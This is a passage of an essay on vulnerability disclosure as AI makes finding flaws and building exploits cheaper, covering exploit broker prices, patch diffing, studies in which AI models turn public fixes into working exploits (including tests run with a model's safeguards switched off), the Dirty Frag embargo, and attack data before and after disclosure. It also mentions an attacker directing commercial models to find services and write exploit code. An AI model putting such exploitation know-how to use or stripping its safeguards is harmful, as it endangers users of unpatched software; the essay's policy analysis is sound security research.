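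People searching with AI can also find the same flaws because they start from the same public records of old ones. OpenAI's *patch the planet*, a page about its programme to help open-source projects, describes a system that takes publicly recorded vulnerabilities, identifies the kind of mistake behind each, and has AI agents look for similar mistakes in other code. The security company Trail of Bits found many more flaws this way. Because the records are public, anyone with a capable model can run much the same search. When someone is deciding whether to publish a flaw, other people may therefore have already found it by starting from an older one. But a full account of it may also lead attackers to similar flaws that nobody has found yet.

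Whether "anyone" has a model capable of finding a flaw depends on the flaw. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, concludes that agents running on publicly available models can find and confirm real flaws without human help, as correctly as experts. Agents have shown the same standard at writing patches only when running on models restricted to selected partners. Even if their reports are correct, public models may miss flaws that restricted ones find.

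OpenAI's two kernel runs suggest that they don't. In July 2026, a run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 flaws of the same kind for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run found 948, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. October's budget was larger, but at July's cost per flaw it would have paid for only about 390. OpenAI may also have improved the rest of the system, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. In a sample of the October exploits, OpenAI also identified at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, and it is withholding the details.

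Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. People had been searching OpenBSD all that time, including the people Ozment studied. Somebody may have found the flaw and kept it secret, but nobody who would have reported it had found it. When a lab finds such a flaw with a model that nobody outside the lab can use, maintainers' experience of duplicate reports is a poor guide to whether attackers know about the flaw. The lab's lead lasts only until attackers get an equally good model.

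Cost is a smaller obstacle. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that searching a moderately large program cost about $150 with Anthropic's Opus model and $30 with its Sonnet model. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text companies charge for) to reach the same conclusion, but its lower price per token kept the cost close to Sonnet's. A much smaller model could not complete the search.

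A researcher can now roughly check whether others could find her flaw with AI, which was hardly possible when the argument was new. She can run several public models on the code, using ordinary instructions without hints, and see how many find it. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a library for web software, that let visitors read files they shouldn't. His agents could find an exploit once he told them roughly what the flaw was about. This shows how little an attacker needs to learn from a vague announcement, but not that an attacker would have found the flaw without one. Sending the code of an embargoed flaw to a commercial AI service is also risky, and Bachmeyer thought that people handling such flaws should use only models that run on their own machines.

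OpenAI's results support Project Zero's version of the argument, that attackers have something equally good, more strongly than the claim that they have the same flaw. If the kernel contains hundreds of ways to take control of a machine and a good model finds them for a few thousand dollars each, publishing one more flaw gives little help to a group with such a model and far more to someone without one.

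### The case for releasing fixes together

Minutes after Madhavapeddy made his fix public, his web server logged visitors trying the same kind of attack. The timing suggests that they learned of the flaw from the fix, although one server's logs are weak evidence. If so, someone was watching for fixes and could act on one almost immediately.

Bagnall based a counter-argument on this in a post to oss-security. He argued that LLMs make secrecy less useful by helping attackers find flaws themselves, but also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it becomes more important that everyone gets the patch at the same time. He added that this matters "to the extent we worry about opportunistic low-skill attacks". The kernel's guide has long allowed a fix to wait up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, so that companies can test it and ship it together.

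Which effect is larger depends on how many attackers already have the flaw and how quickly a fix reaches users. Suppose ten attackers would use a flaw, and two already have it. Under an embargo, the fix takes 14 days and reaches users on the day it becomes public. The two attackers have 14 days each, or 28 attacker-days. If the maintainers work in public, they finish the fix in 3 days, but the companies that supply the software to users need another week to deliver it. All ten attackers can use the flaw during that week, because they can build an exploit from the public fix. The total is 2 × 3 + 10 × 7, or 76 attacker-days. With these numbers, working in public is better only if at least seven of the ten already have the flaw.

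If the software instead updates itself within a day of the fix, the total for working in public falls to 2 × 3 + 10 × 1, or 16, which is less than the embargo's total. Working in public would still have the lower total if only one attacker knew of the flaw beforehand. Both sums assume that every attacker can immediately turn a fix into an exploit, which overstates the harm from working in public. They also assume that secrecy slows the repair by eleven days. Bachmeyer thought secrecy does slow repairs, but nobody in the exchange measured by how much.

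Bagnall gave a similar reason against having one rule for every project. He knew engineers whose full-time job seemed to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running large data centres, while their own workstations updated smaller programs automatically. Samba was carrying on "more or less as before".

The kernel is one of the harder cases, because a fix in its public code may take a long time to reach a phone. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of how kernel fixes reach Android, found that AI agents can now turn public fixes into working exploits for hundreds of dollars each. Keeping the reproducer private still stops people who can only copy what others post, but does little to stop anyone with a capable model and a few hundred dollars.

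## What exploit prices show about how scarce the knowledge is

Brokers publicly offer millions of dollars for a single working exploit. Nobody would pay that much if every serious attacker already had it, so high prices look like strong evidence against the claim that attackers already know. Even the NSA budgeted $25.1 million in 2013 to buy vulnerabilities secretly, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which compiles about 150 prices from court records, leaks, price lists and news reports.

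A purchase shows that the buyer didn't have the exploit and knew of no cheaper way to get one as good, but others may already have had it.

### Buyers, sellers and their contracts

A researcher can sell a flaw to the software's maker through a bounty programme, to a government or its contractors, or to criminals. RAND calls these the white, grey and black markets. Bounty programmes often want only enough detail to fix the flaw, and around 2016 two large bounty platforms paid averages of about $300 and $650. Governments and criminals want exploits that work reliably, and most grey-market exploits sold for between $50,000 and $100,000. Some sellers go through brokers, while others deal directly with a few customers or lease their exploits, typically for two years. Spyware firms buy exploits to build into surveillance products they sell to police and intelligence services.

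One such firm, Hacking Team of Italy, lost its email archive to a hacker in 2015. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the emails to reconstruct the firm's purchases. In October 2013 a Russian freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov, sold the company an exploit for Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in, for $45,000. Hacking Team had three days to test it and agreed to pay in three monthly instalments of $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, which would stop if Adobe patched the flaw. In April 2015 Toropov sold the company another Flash exploit for $39,000. Adobe patched that flaw within a month, and he supplied a replacement for free. The American broker Netragard's contract similarly reduced the payment if a patch came before the last instalment.

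Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, so he presumably expected to find about three buyers for each exploit. Another broker asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, which suggests it expected barely more than one sale. RAND found that buyers generally demand exclusivity but have trouble enforcing it. One team of exploit writers told RAND that brokers had resold its work to several parties.

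Both sides clearly expected a patch to destroy much of an exploit's value. But the instalments stop when the maker patches the flaw, not when another attacker finds it. A buyer can keep using a flaw that five other groups also have, as long as the maker doesn't know about it. The other groups matter mainly because one of them may get caught and reveal the flaw to the maker. So the contracts are better evidence that defenders don't know about a flaw than that other attackers don't.

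Buyers also protected themselves against sellers. Hacking Team's technical chief believed that VUPEN, an exploit dealer, deliberately exposed flaws from its own stock after a set period so that customers would keep buying.

### Advertised prices and recorded sales

In September 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for iPhone exploits (Hackett, 2015, *Jailbreaks wanted*). In November it published a full price list, which Paganini (2015, *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*) called one of the most comprehensive views yet of this market. The standard offer was $500,000 for an iPhone exploit and $100,000 for an Android one. A year later Zerodium tripled its iPhone offer to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*).

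By 2023 Zerodium was offering up to $2 million for iPhone exploits and $2.5 million for Android exploits. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for either kind, according to Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*, which also gives Zerodium's prices. Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, set aside $30 million for exploits in 2024, and by 2026 it was offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits, according to the news site ForkLog. In October 2025 Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million, for an exploit that needs no action by the victim, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

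Higher prices don't necessarily mean that fewer people can break into phones, because demand also raises prices. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero had raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in a single step, which it attributed to high demand, and phones had not suddenly become a hundred times harder to attack. ForkLog attributes the rise in prices since Zerodium's best years partly to competitors with more money, and also to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shorten the life of an exploit.

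These are all offers, and usually the maximum for a perfect exploit. Far fewer actual sales are on record:

| Date | What the buyer got | Seller and buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2007 | Linux exploit | Charlie Miller, to a US agency | $50,000 |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | An anonymous developer, to a US government contractor | $250,000 |
| 2013–2015 | Three Flash exploits, not exclusive | Toropov, to Hacking Team | $39,000 to $45,000 each |
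| 2014 | Adobe Reader exploit | Netragard, to Hacking Team | $80,500 |
| 2016 | A way into the iPhone in the San Bernardino case | Azimuth Security, to the FBI | $900,000 |
| 2020–2025 | Eight stolen exploits | Peter Williams, to Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

The Hacking Team figures come from Tsyrklevich and the rest from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. The compilation is useful but may contain errors. It lists two deals between Hacking Team and a broker, worth $95,000 and about $200,000, as real transactions, but Tsyrklevich found no sign that Hacking Team had bought anything from that broker.

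The compilation also estimates that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, and uses the last sale in the table to show how far an offer can exceed a payment. Williams, a general manager at Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole the exploits from his employer and received about $162,500 for each, less than 1% of the $20 million offer. The comparison is unfair because the $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone and Williams was selling stolen goods.

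RAND's interviewees disagreed about how much to trust published prices. Several said that sellers commonly exaggerate prices to anyone who might publish them, while one firm said its own prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list.

### The cost of the work

According to RAND's records, the exploit writers in its study took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. The quickest took one day and the slowest 955, but 71% took a month or less. Finding the flaw took about another month on average, according to people in the business. Assuming a salary of $150,000 and overheads of 40%, RAND estimated the labour cost at about $30,000 per exploit. It concluded that most of the price comes from the exploit's value to the buyer and the lack of supply, rather than from labour.

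RAND acknowledged that the $30,000 leaves out failed searches. It also leaves out exploits that nobody buys, and other figures in the study suggest that together these omissions matter a great deal. One team said each of its researchers finished about four working exploits a year. At $210,000 a year for salary and overheads, that is $52,500 per exploit. Another group said about half its exploits went unsold. A team with the first group's output and the second group's sales rate would spend $105,000 on labour for every exploit it sold, more than most exploits fetch. Selling the same exploit several times would bring the cost down, but labour could still account for most of the price of an ordinary exploit. This would also explain why RAND found few companies that live on exploits alone.

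If so, these prices mainly reflect a shortage of people who can do the work. RAND's sources put the number of top-level researchers between 300 and 3,000. A government that wants an exploit can hire a few of them, and RAND thought any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. This supports Project Zero's version of the argument, that capable attackers have or can get something equally good. The argument doesn't extend to low-skill attackers, who don't have $50,000 to spend and would get a published exploit for free.

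### What else the price pays for

The same flaw can be worth very different amounts to different buyers. Before Miller sold his Linux exploit for $50,000, one US agency had offered $10,000 for it, and another had offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux. The FBI paid $900,000 because it badly wanted to open one phone. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price, only the value of the access a specific buyer expects to get from it, minus various costs.

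One of those costs is maintenance. A software update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw, and someone then has to repair the exploit. Ellis estimates that for the hardest targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months. Buyers also pay for testing. Some exploit writers RAND interviewed ran each exploit about a thousand times on every configuration they expected to encounter.

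Criminals even pay for exploits of published vulnerabilities. The security company Trend Micro studied underground markets from January 2023 to January 2026 and found lasting demand for such exploits. A public description of a flaw is evidently not enough for these buyers, who are paying for working code. This fits the history of phf, where break-ins rose only after somebody wrote a script.

A high price also doesn't mean that the buyer is the only one with the flaw. Operation Zero paid Williams for exploits that his American employer already had. Hacking Team bought Flash exploits from Toropov even though he probably resold them to others. It had owned the first for almost a year and a half when Adobe patched the flaw in April 2015, and the second for about as long when the leak of Hacking Team's emails revealed that flaw to Adobe. A researcher who had found either flaw in 2014 could truthfully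 have said that attackers already knew about it. But these cases involve flaws that an attacker chose to buy, so they can't show how often attackers already know about the flaws that researchers find.

### Phones and plug-ins

Prices vary so much between products that scarcity must vary too. Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits, but up to $200,000 for exploits of two brands of firewall and $150,000 for Microsoft Word. Brokers will take any exploit that meets their description, so an offer of several million dollars for a phone exploit suggests that buyers have trouble finding any suitable one. That counts against both the claim that attackers already know and Project Zero's version of it, though a buyer may want a spare in case somebody patches the vulnerability its current exploit uses.

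Flaws in much web software are at the other end of the market. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied underground adverts for exploits from January to October 2026, and Antipov (2026) summarises the results in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress, a system for running websites, for 15%. Nearly all the WordPress offers were for add-ons by outside developers. One seller offered five flaws in a single add-on and another offered seven in a group of them, which suggests that such flaws are not rare. Searching for flaws with AI is also now so cheap that a buyer may not need a seller.

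A low price is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may mean that many attackers have the exploit, that few want it, or that it doesn't work. In April 2026 someone advertised a complete iPhone exploit for $17,000, or from $900 without exclusivity, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit is about 400 times the $17,000 price. The seller may have had no way to reach a broker, but fraud seems more likely. Hacking Team apparently bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

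### Whether AI has lowered prices

AI has made parts of the work much cheaper. The security company Xint had several publicly available models search for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that models couldn't find the flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. However, Xint already knew there was a flaw to find, and an attacker would still have to turn it into an exploit. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that another company, XBOW, used the model to build a Chrome attack from three flaws in six days. The $250,000 in the headline is a valuation, not a sale price, and Google has since fixed all three flaws.

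There are no good public data on whether exploits now sell for less. Brokers' price lists show only what the brokers say they will pay, and actual sales tend to become public years later, through a leak or a trial. The most recent sales in the table above predate the models of 2026.

People in the trade disagree about where the market is heading. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defines a half-day as a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily. The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw yet, but a buyer has to assume that it will be found soon and can't be confident that a rival doesn't already have it. d'Antoine, who works for the security firm Margin Research, expects a volatile market that could swing quickly between glut and shortage. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that discovery is not becoming a commodity, and treats a broker's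 price of $9 million as a conservative measure of what exclusive knowledge is worth. AISLE sells AI security products, so it has an interest in a high valuation.

Even reliable prices would be hard to interpret without knowing how long exploits last. Suppose a spy agency pays $1 million for an exploit that works for two years, or $500,000 a year. AI tools then cut the price to $400,000, but other people use the same tools to find the flaws, so each exploit lasts only six months. To keep its access, the agency now has to buy two exploits a year for $800,000, which is 60% more than it paid before.

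## How a published patch reveals the vulnerability it fixes

A patch destroys much of an exploit's value to its buyer, but it also gives every other attacker a way to find the flaw. Even if nobody publishes details, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one.

In the file-transfer program from the first section, the programmer reserved room for a file name of 256 characters and forgot to check that the name would fit. In simplified form, the relevant lines before and after the patch might read:

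```
Old:  copy the visitor's file name into the reserved space

New:  if the file name is longer than 256 characters, refuse it
      copy the visitor's file name into the reserved space
```

Even if the company's notice mentions only "stability improvements", someone who compares the two versions learns which part of the program was faulty and that a name of more than 256 characters triggers the fault. This is most of what they need to reproduce the fault, but they don't yet have an exploit.

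### Compiled files and public code

Companies that keep their source code secret ship only compiled files, which contain processor instructions and few of the names and comments that help people read a program. Patch diffing therefore requires special tools that translate the instructions back into rough code and list the changes, many of which have nothing to do with security. Attackers do this work anyway. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month, and the industry calls the next day "Exploit Wednesday", according to Akamai's *Patch Wednesday*. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, built an AI system that compares the files and explains the patched flaw, including how to trigger it. The system did this without human help more than 80% of the time.

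With open-source software, anyone can read the change, usually with a message from the developer explaining it. The change may also be public well before users can install it. For 18 security fixes in the Firefox browser, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 19 days between the public fix and the release that contained it. Linux kernel fixes can take longer to reach users. Developers first fix the main version, then copy the fix into older versions they still support, and the distributions (the companies and projects that package Linux for users) copy it again from there. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), this often takes dozens of days, and some overlooked fixes took more than half a year. Until then, those users have no patch to install, so the flaw is still a zero-day for them even though its location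 is already public.

### Exploits from Windows patches in 2008

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do much of this work by itself. They reasoned that when a patch adds a missing check, an input that fails the new check will probably exploit the old program.

Their worked example is a program that adds 2 or 3 to a number the user supplies and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum above about 4.29 billion wraps around to nearly zero, and the program reserves far too little. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the original number. Only three of the 4.29 billion possible inputs fail that check, so someone trying numbers at random would almost never hit one, but someone who has seen the check can calculate all three.

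The system worked the same way on real software. It compared the compiled files to find new checks, wrote out the conditions under which an input would reach a check and fail it, and used a solver (a program that finds values satisfying such conditions) to produce an input. It then tried that input on the unpatched version. Brumley and colleagues tested the system on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each in under seven minutes, including the time to compare the files. The fastest took less than 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws.

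But they counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, and several of their exploits at first only crashed the program. To take control, they had to launch some attacks repeatedly until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit required. The method also worked only on patches that add a check. If the company in the invented case had simply reserved more room for the file name, the patch would have contained no new check for the system to analyze.

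Still, patches took much longer than minutes to arrive. About 80% of the computers using Windows Update checked for a new patch within a day, so an attacker who received it first could in principle attack most of the others before they updated.

### AI systems that start from a patch

Early results for language models varied widely. *FORGE* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 one-days from their public descriptions, and another in which the best system exploited only 13% of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Success evidently depends heavily on which flaws the researchers choose.

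Pu and colleagues used a harder and larger set of 100 Linux kernel flaws that researchers had already exploited for a Google reward programme. They gave an AI agent the fix for each flaw and a copy of the kernel from just before the fix, but no internet access. In a single run, the agent produced reproducers for 56 of the flaws, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per attempt. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. The model did nearly as well on fixes made after its training data ended (52%) as on earlier ones (59%), so it probably wasn't just remembering published exploits. It succeeded on only 29% of the flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

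A reproducer may still be far from a working exploit. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested models on 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Publicly available models reached the faulty code in nearly every case and could often crash the program, but they almost never took control of it. A model that was not public took control in 18 of the 41 cases.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured both steps. For Firefox, they gave each model the public code change and the versions before and after it. They withheld the official advisory, the bug report and the test that the developers had written for the fix. For Windows, the models had no source code and worked from the compiled files, a rough reconstruction of the code, a list of changes and Microsoft's short advisory. These were the results for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model and the best public model in the test, Opus 4.8,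 with its safeguards switched off:

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview: patches turned into a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview: patches turned into a working exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8: patches turned into a crash | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8: patches turned into a working exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model used 13 of them to crash the system, though Microsoft's ratings cover exploits, not crashes.

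Neither set of exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox exploits worked only on the browser's JavaScript engine running by itself, and the Windows exploits worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that were public but not yet released to users. The exploits required only one click from the victim.

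### The embargo on Dirty Frag

In late April 2026, Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, found two flaws in the Linux kernel, together known as Dirty Frag. They let someone with a limited account take full control of a machine running any major distribution. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim told the kernel's maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April, and sent patches to the public mailing list for kernel networking. On 7 May he sent the details and his exploit to a private list where the distributions coordinate their releases, under an embargo meant to last five days. According to Kim's timeline, quoted by the forum user Sunspear, everyone had agreed to publish the exploit if an outsider published it first.

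An outsider did so the same day. This person had noticed the public fix and worked out what it meant, according to Jeff Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026). Kim then published everything with the distributions' agreement, and they rushed to release fixes, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

The outsider had published an exploit for only one of the two flaws, so the claim that attackers already knew was true of that flaw but much weaker for the other. Kim's release covered both. The next day Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, wrote that the first flaw was fixed in the latest ones, but the second was "not fixed in any released kernel version yet". Kim's proposed patch for the second flaw had been public for a week, so an attacker could perhaps have worked out the flaw from the patch, but the release made that unnecessary. But administrators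 who knew about the second flaw could protect themselves by switching off the affected part of the kernel.

Kaufman sees the case as a clash between coordinated disclosure and the view, common among kernel developers, that "bugs are bugs". Developers who hold that view fix a security flaw in public like any other bug, as fast as they can and without drawing attention to it, and hope nobody notices it among the other changes. Kim combined the two approaches by publishing the fix while keeping the explanation secret.

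Kaufman argues that AI undermines both. Silent fixes are easier to spot because a model can cheaply check every change, and because more of the changes are now security fixes. When security fixes are more common, a larger share of a tool's alerts are real, even if the tool is no better than before. Suppose a tool recognises 90% of security fixes but also wrongly flags 5% of other changes. If 10 of 1,000 changes are security fixes, the tool flags 9 of them and about 50 others, so only 15% of its alerts are real. If 50 are security fixes, about half the alerts are real. Even the 15% rate would be useful to an attacker. Trying to reproduce a vulnerability from each of the 59 flagged changes would cost about $350, based on the $6 average cost of a failed attempt in Pu and colleagues' study.

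Kaufman also asked three AI models whether one of the Dirty Frag fixes looked like a security patch. With the developer's message, all three identified it as one. From the code alone, one answer was a confident yes, one a probable yes and one a probable no. He warned against drawing strong conclusions, since he ran each model only once and did not test them on ordinary changes.

Kaufman argues against long embargoes because others now find the same flaw too quickly. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did. Kaufman tentatively favours very short embargoes, which AI could make practical by helping defenders write fixes faster. But the Dirty Frag embargo was meant to last only five days, and it failed on the first day. A shorter one would have helped only if the distributions had received the details when the fix first became public, a week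 earlier.

### What is left to withhold

Before a patch is published, "attackers already know it" is usually a guess. Afterwards, it is much safer to claim only that attackers can work out the vulnerability if they spend the time and money. A researcher deciding when to publish her proof of concept therefore needs to consider how long each kind of attacker would take to work it out without her help.

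Suppose a researcher waits 30 days after the patch to publish the details, as Google Project Zero does. If an expert group needs 20 days to build an exploit from the patch, withholding them delays the group by 20 days, or by only one day if AI cuts the work to that. A low-skill attacker who can't use the patch must wait the full 30 days, unless someone else publishes an exploit first. As experts get faster, the case for withholding details therefore depends more on low-skill attackers.

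Even experts can't always build an exploit from a patch. Mythos Preview failed to build one for 23 of the 39 flaws in Anthropic's two tests. A published exploit for any of those 23 would still have helped a group using that model, though a newer model might have built exploits for more of them.

It is less clear how far AI has closed the gap for low-skill attackers. Xiao and colleagues write that one person with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because specialists prepared the files, the test machines and the checks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. That is closer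 to what Xiao and colleagues describe, but these engineers worked at an AI company and used a model that was unavailable to the public.

Lawfare describes a more worrying real attack, in which the attacker gave mostly vague instructions to two older commercial models, and the models found exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected data. Lawfare argues that the same attacker could now do this with a model running on their own computer, where safeguards are easy to remove. Safeguards do stop some requests. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

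Restricting the best models also helps only for a limited time. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general measure of capability. And low-skill attackers don't need to run a model if someone with $1,000 builds the exploit and posts it. But that person may not want to share it, and *SoK* has so far found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack.

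### Closing the gap between patch and update

The most direct response is to install patches faster. Firefox updates itself and needs only a restart, and Mozilla recently began releasing small updates about weekly instead of monthly. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for organisations, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Elsewhere, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, according to a study cited in *SoK*. Companies delay partly because an update may break something they depend on. Schneier suggests in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI could shorten the delay by testing updates on a simulated copy of a company's systems. That would help less with medical devices and factory equipment, which can often be updated only at fixed times.

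Another reply is to let everyone patch at the same moment. Brumley and colleagues proposed sending out encrypted patches, so that nobody can study them, and releasing a short key once most machines have a copy. How much this helps depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw. Suppose ten attackers could exploit a readable patch immediately, and machines receive it evenly over four days. The average machine is then exposed to ten attackers for two days, or 20 attacker-days. With an encrypted patch, every machine waits the full four days, but only the attackers who already knew about the flaw can exploit it. If two knew, each machine's exposure is 8 attacker-days. If more than five knew, encryption increases the exposure. Encryption also does nothing for machines that are switched off when the key comes out, and it doesn't suit projects that write their fixes in public.

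Such projects can write less informative messages instead. When Pu and colleagues removed the developers' messages from the fixes, the agent's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. The whole drop came from fixes whose messages had mentioned a bug; for the other 13, the rate was 46% either way. Vague messages hinder attackers somewhat, but they also hinder defenders. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) notes that silent fixes are hard to pick out from the growing number of ordinary changes, which delays updates for people who use the code in their own products. A distribution has to recognise every urgent fix, even though an attacker needs to recognise only one useful fix.

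The finder and the maker can also hold back tests, reproducers and exploits until most people have updated, which is the aim of the kernel's rule for bugs found with AI. This hinders people who can only copy such material, but Mythos Preview used 14 of 18 Firefox fixes to produce crashes without any of it. Holding back details also makes it harder for outsiders to check the patch. *SoK* cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. Dirty Frag came to light through such a check. When another kernel flaw, Copy Fail, became public in April, Kim saw that the fixes for it were not enough and sent in a patch the same day.

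## Attacks measured before and after publication

Experiments with patches show what attackers could learn from a publication, but not how many attackers use it. Measuring that requires records of attacks on many flaws, starting before the flaws were public. Security companies often have such records without realising it, because a malicious file that nobody recognised in March may still be in their logs when somebody identifies it in December.

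### Eighteen flaws on eleven million computers

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched logs of this kind at Symantec, the antivirus company where both worked. Some customers had agreed to let Symantec record every program file their computers downloaded, harmless or not. The records covered 11 million Windows computers and went back to February 2008.

Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards from flaws that were already public. For each flaw, they looked up the virus signatures that detected attacks on it, listed the files those signatures had flagged, and searched download records for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they concluded that somebody had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

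Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that had been attacked before disclosure. They could find no earlier report of zero-day attacks for 11 of them. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. Some may have started before the records did, so Bilge and Dumitras treat these durations as minimums. Public databases listed an exploit date for only four of the 18 flaws, each within a day of disclosure.

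This is strong evidence that some attackers know about some flaws long before the public does. But attackers used most of the flaws sparingly. Before disclosure, half of the 18 flaws had each been used against at most 12 of the 11 million computers, and only three had been used against more than about a hundred. Those three were apparently used against 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers, but these figures may be too high because one signature can cover a whole family of malicious programs, and the search counted the family's earliest file even if the family only began using the flaw later.

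After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different files exploiting each flaw rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Both sides of the debate can cite these data, because at least one attacker already knew about each of the 18 flaws before disclosure, but far more attacks came afterwards.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The figure of 100,000 is the extreme case, and the chart of attacks shows only six flaws. Bilge and Dumitras also counted downloads of particular files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it. Attackers often alter a file slightly for each victim, so the search for downloads would have missed early copies that nobody caught later. The change of method alone could easily produce a twofold rise, but a rise of several thousandfold is much harder to explain that way.

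The search also missed at least 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. (The paper gives the analysts' total as 31, although its yearly figures add up to 43.) Some of those attacks came through websites or documents, which the download records didn't cover, and others had too few targets to show up among 11 million computers. The number of flaws attacked before disclosure was therefore higher than 18. But the data don't measure what share of all flaws attackers knew about, because the search picked out only flaws that had been attacked.

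### Published flaws compared with secret ones

A simple count of attacks before and after disclosure can also mislead, because attacks on all flaws may be rising or falling at the time. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) accounted for this by using flaws that were still secret as a control group. Their data came from 14 honeypots, computers put on the internet only to record attacks. A honeypot has no real users, so nearly everything that reaches it is suspicious.

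They picked 328 flaws at random from ICAT, the database Rescorla had used, and checked the honeypots' recorded traffic for attacks on them during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret when the recording began, and attackers were already using a few of these, on average about 250 days before publication. That is close to Bilge and Dumitras's figure, though some of the early attacks may have been misidentified, because a signature written later might match an older attack that looks similar.

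For each period, Arora and colleagues compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change in attacks on secret ones. They concluded that publishing a flaw without a patch adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and that patching an already published flaw removes 0.48.

These two figures appear to depend on an arithmetic error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect of publishing drops to about 0.25 attacks a day, too small to distinguish from chance given the paper's standard error of 0.33, and the benefit of patching disappears. In a separate regression in the paper, the effect of publishing is 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch raises attacks instead of lowering them. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked, so a few busy weeks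 can change the result. The study's design is good, but it has too little data to show much about the size of the effect.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, by Mitra and Ransbotham, uses far more data. It compares flaws that finders published in full with flaws that they first reported privately. According to the pair's post for the LSE Business Review, the data consist of 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, produced at 960 firms by intrusion detection systems, which watch a company's network for signs of attack.

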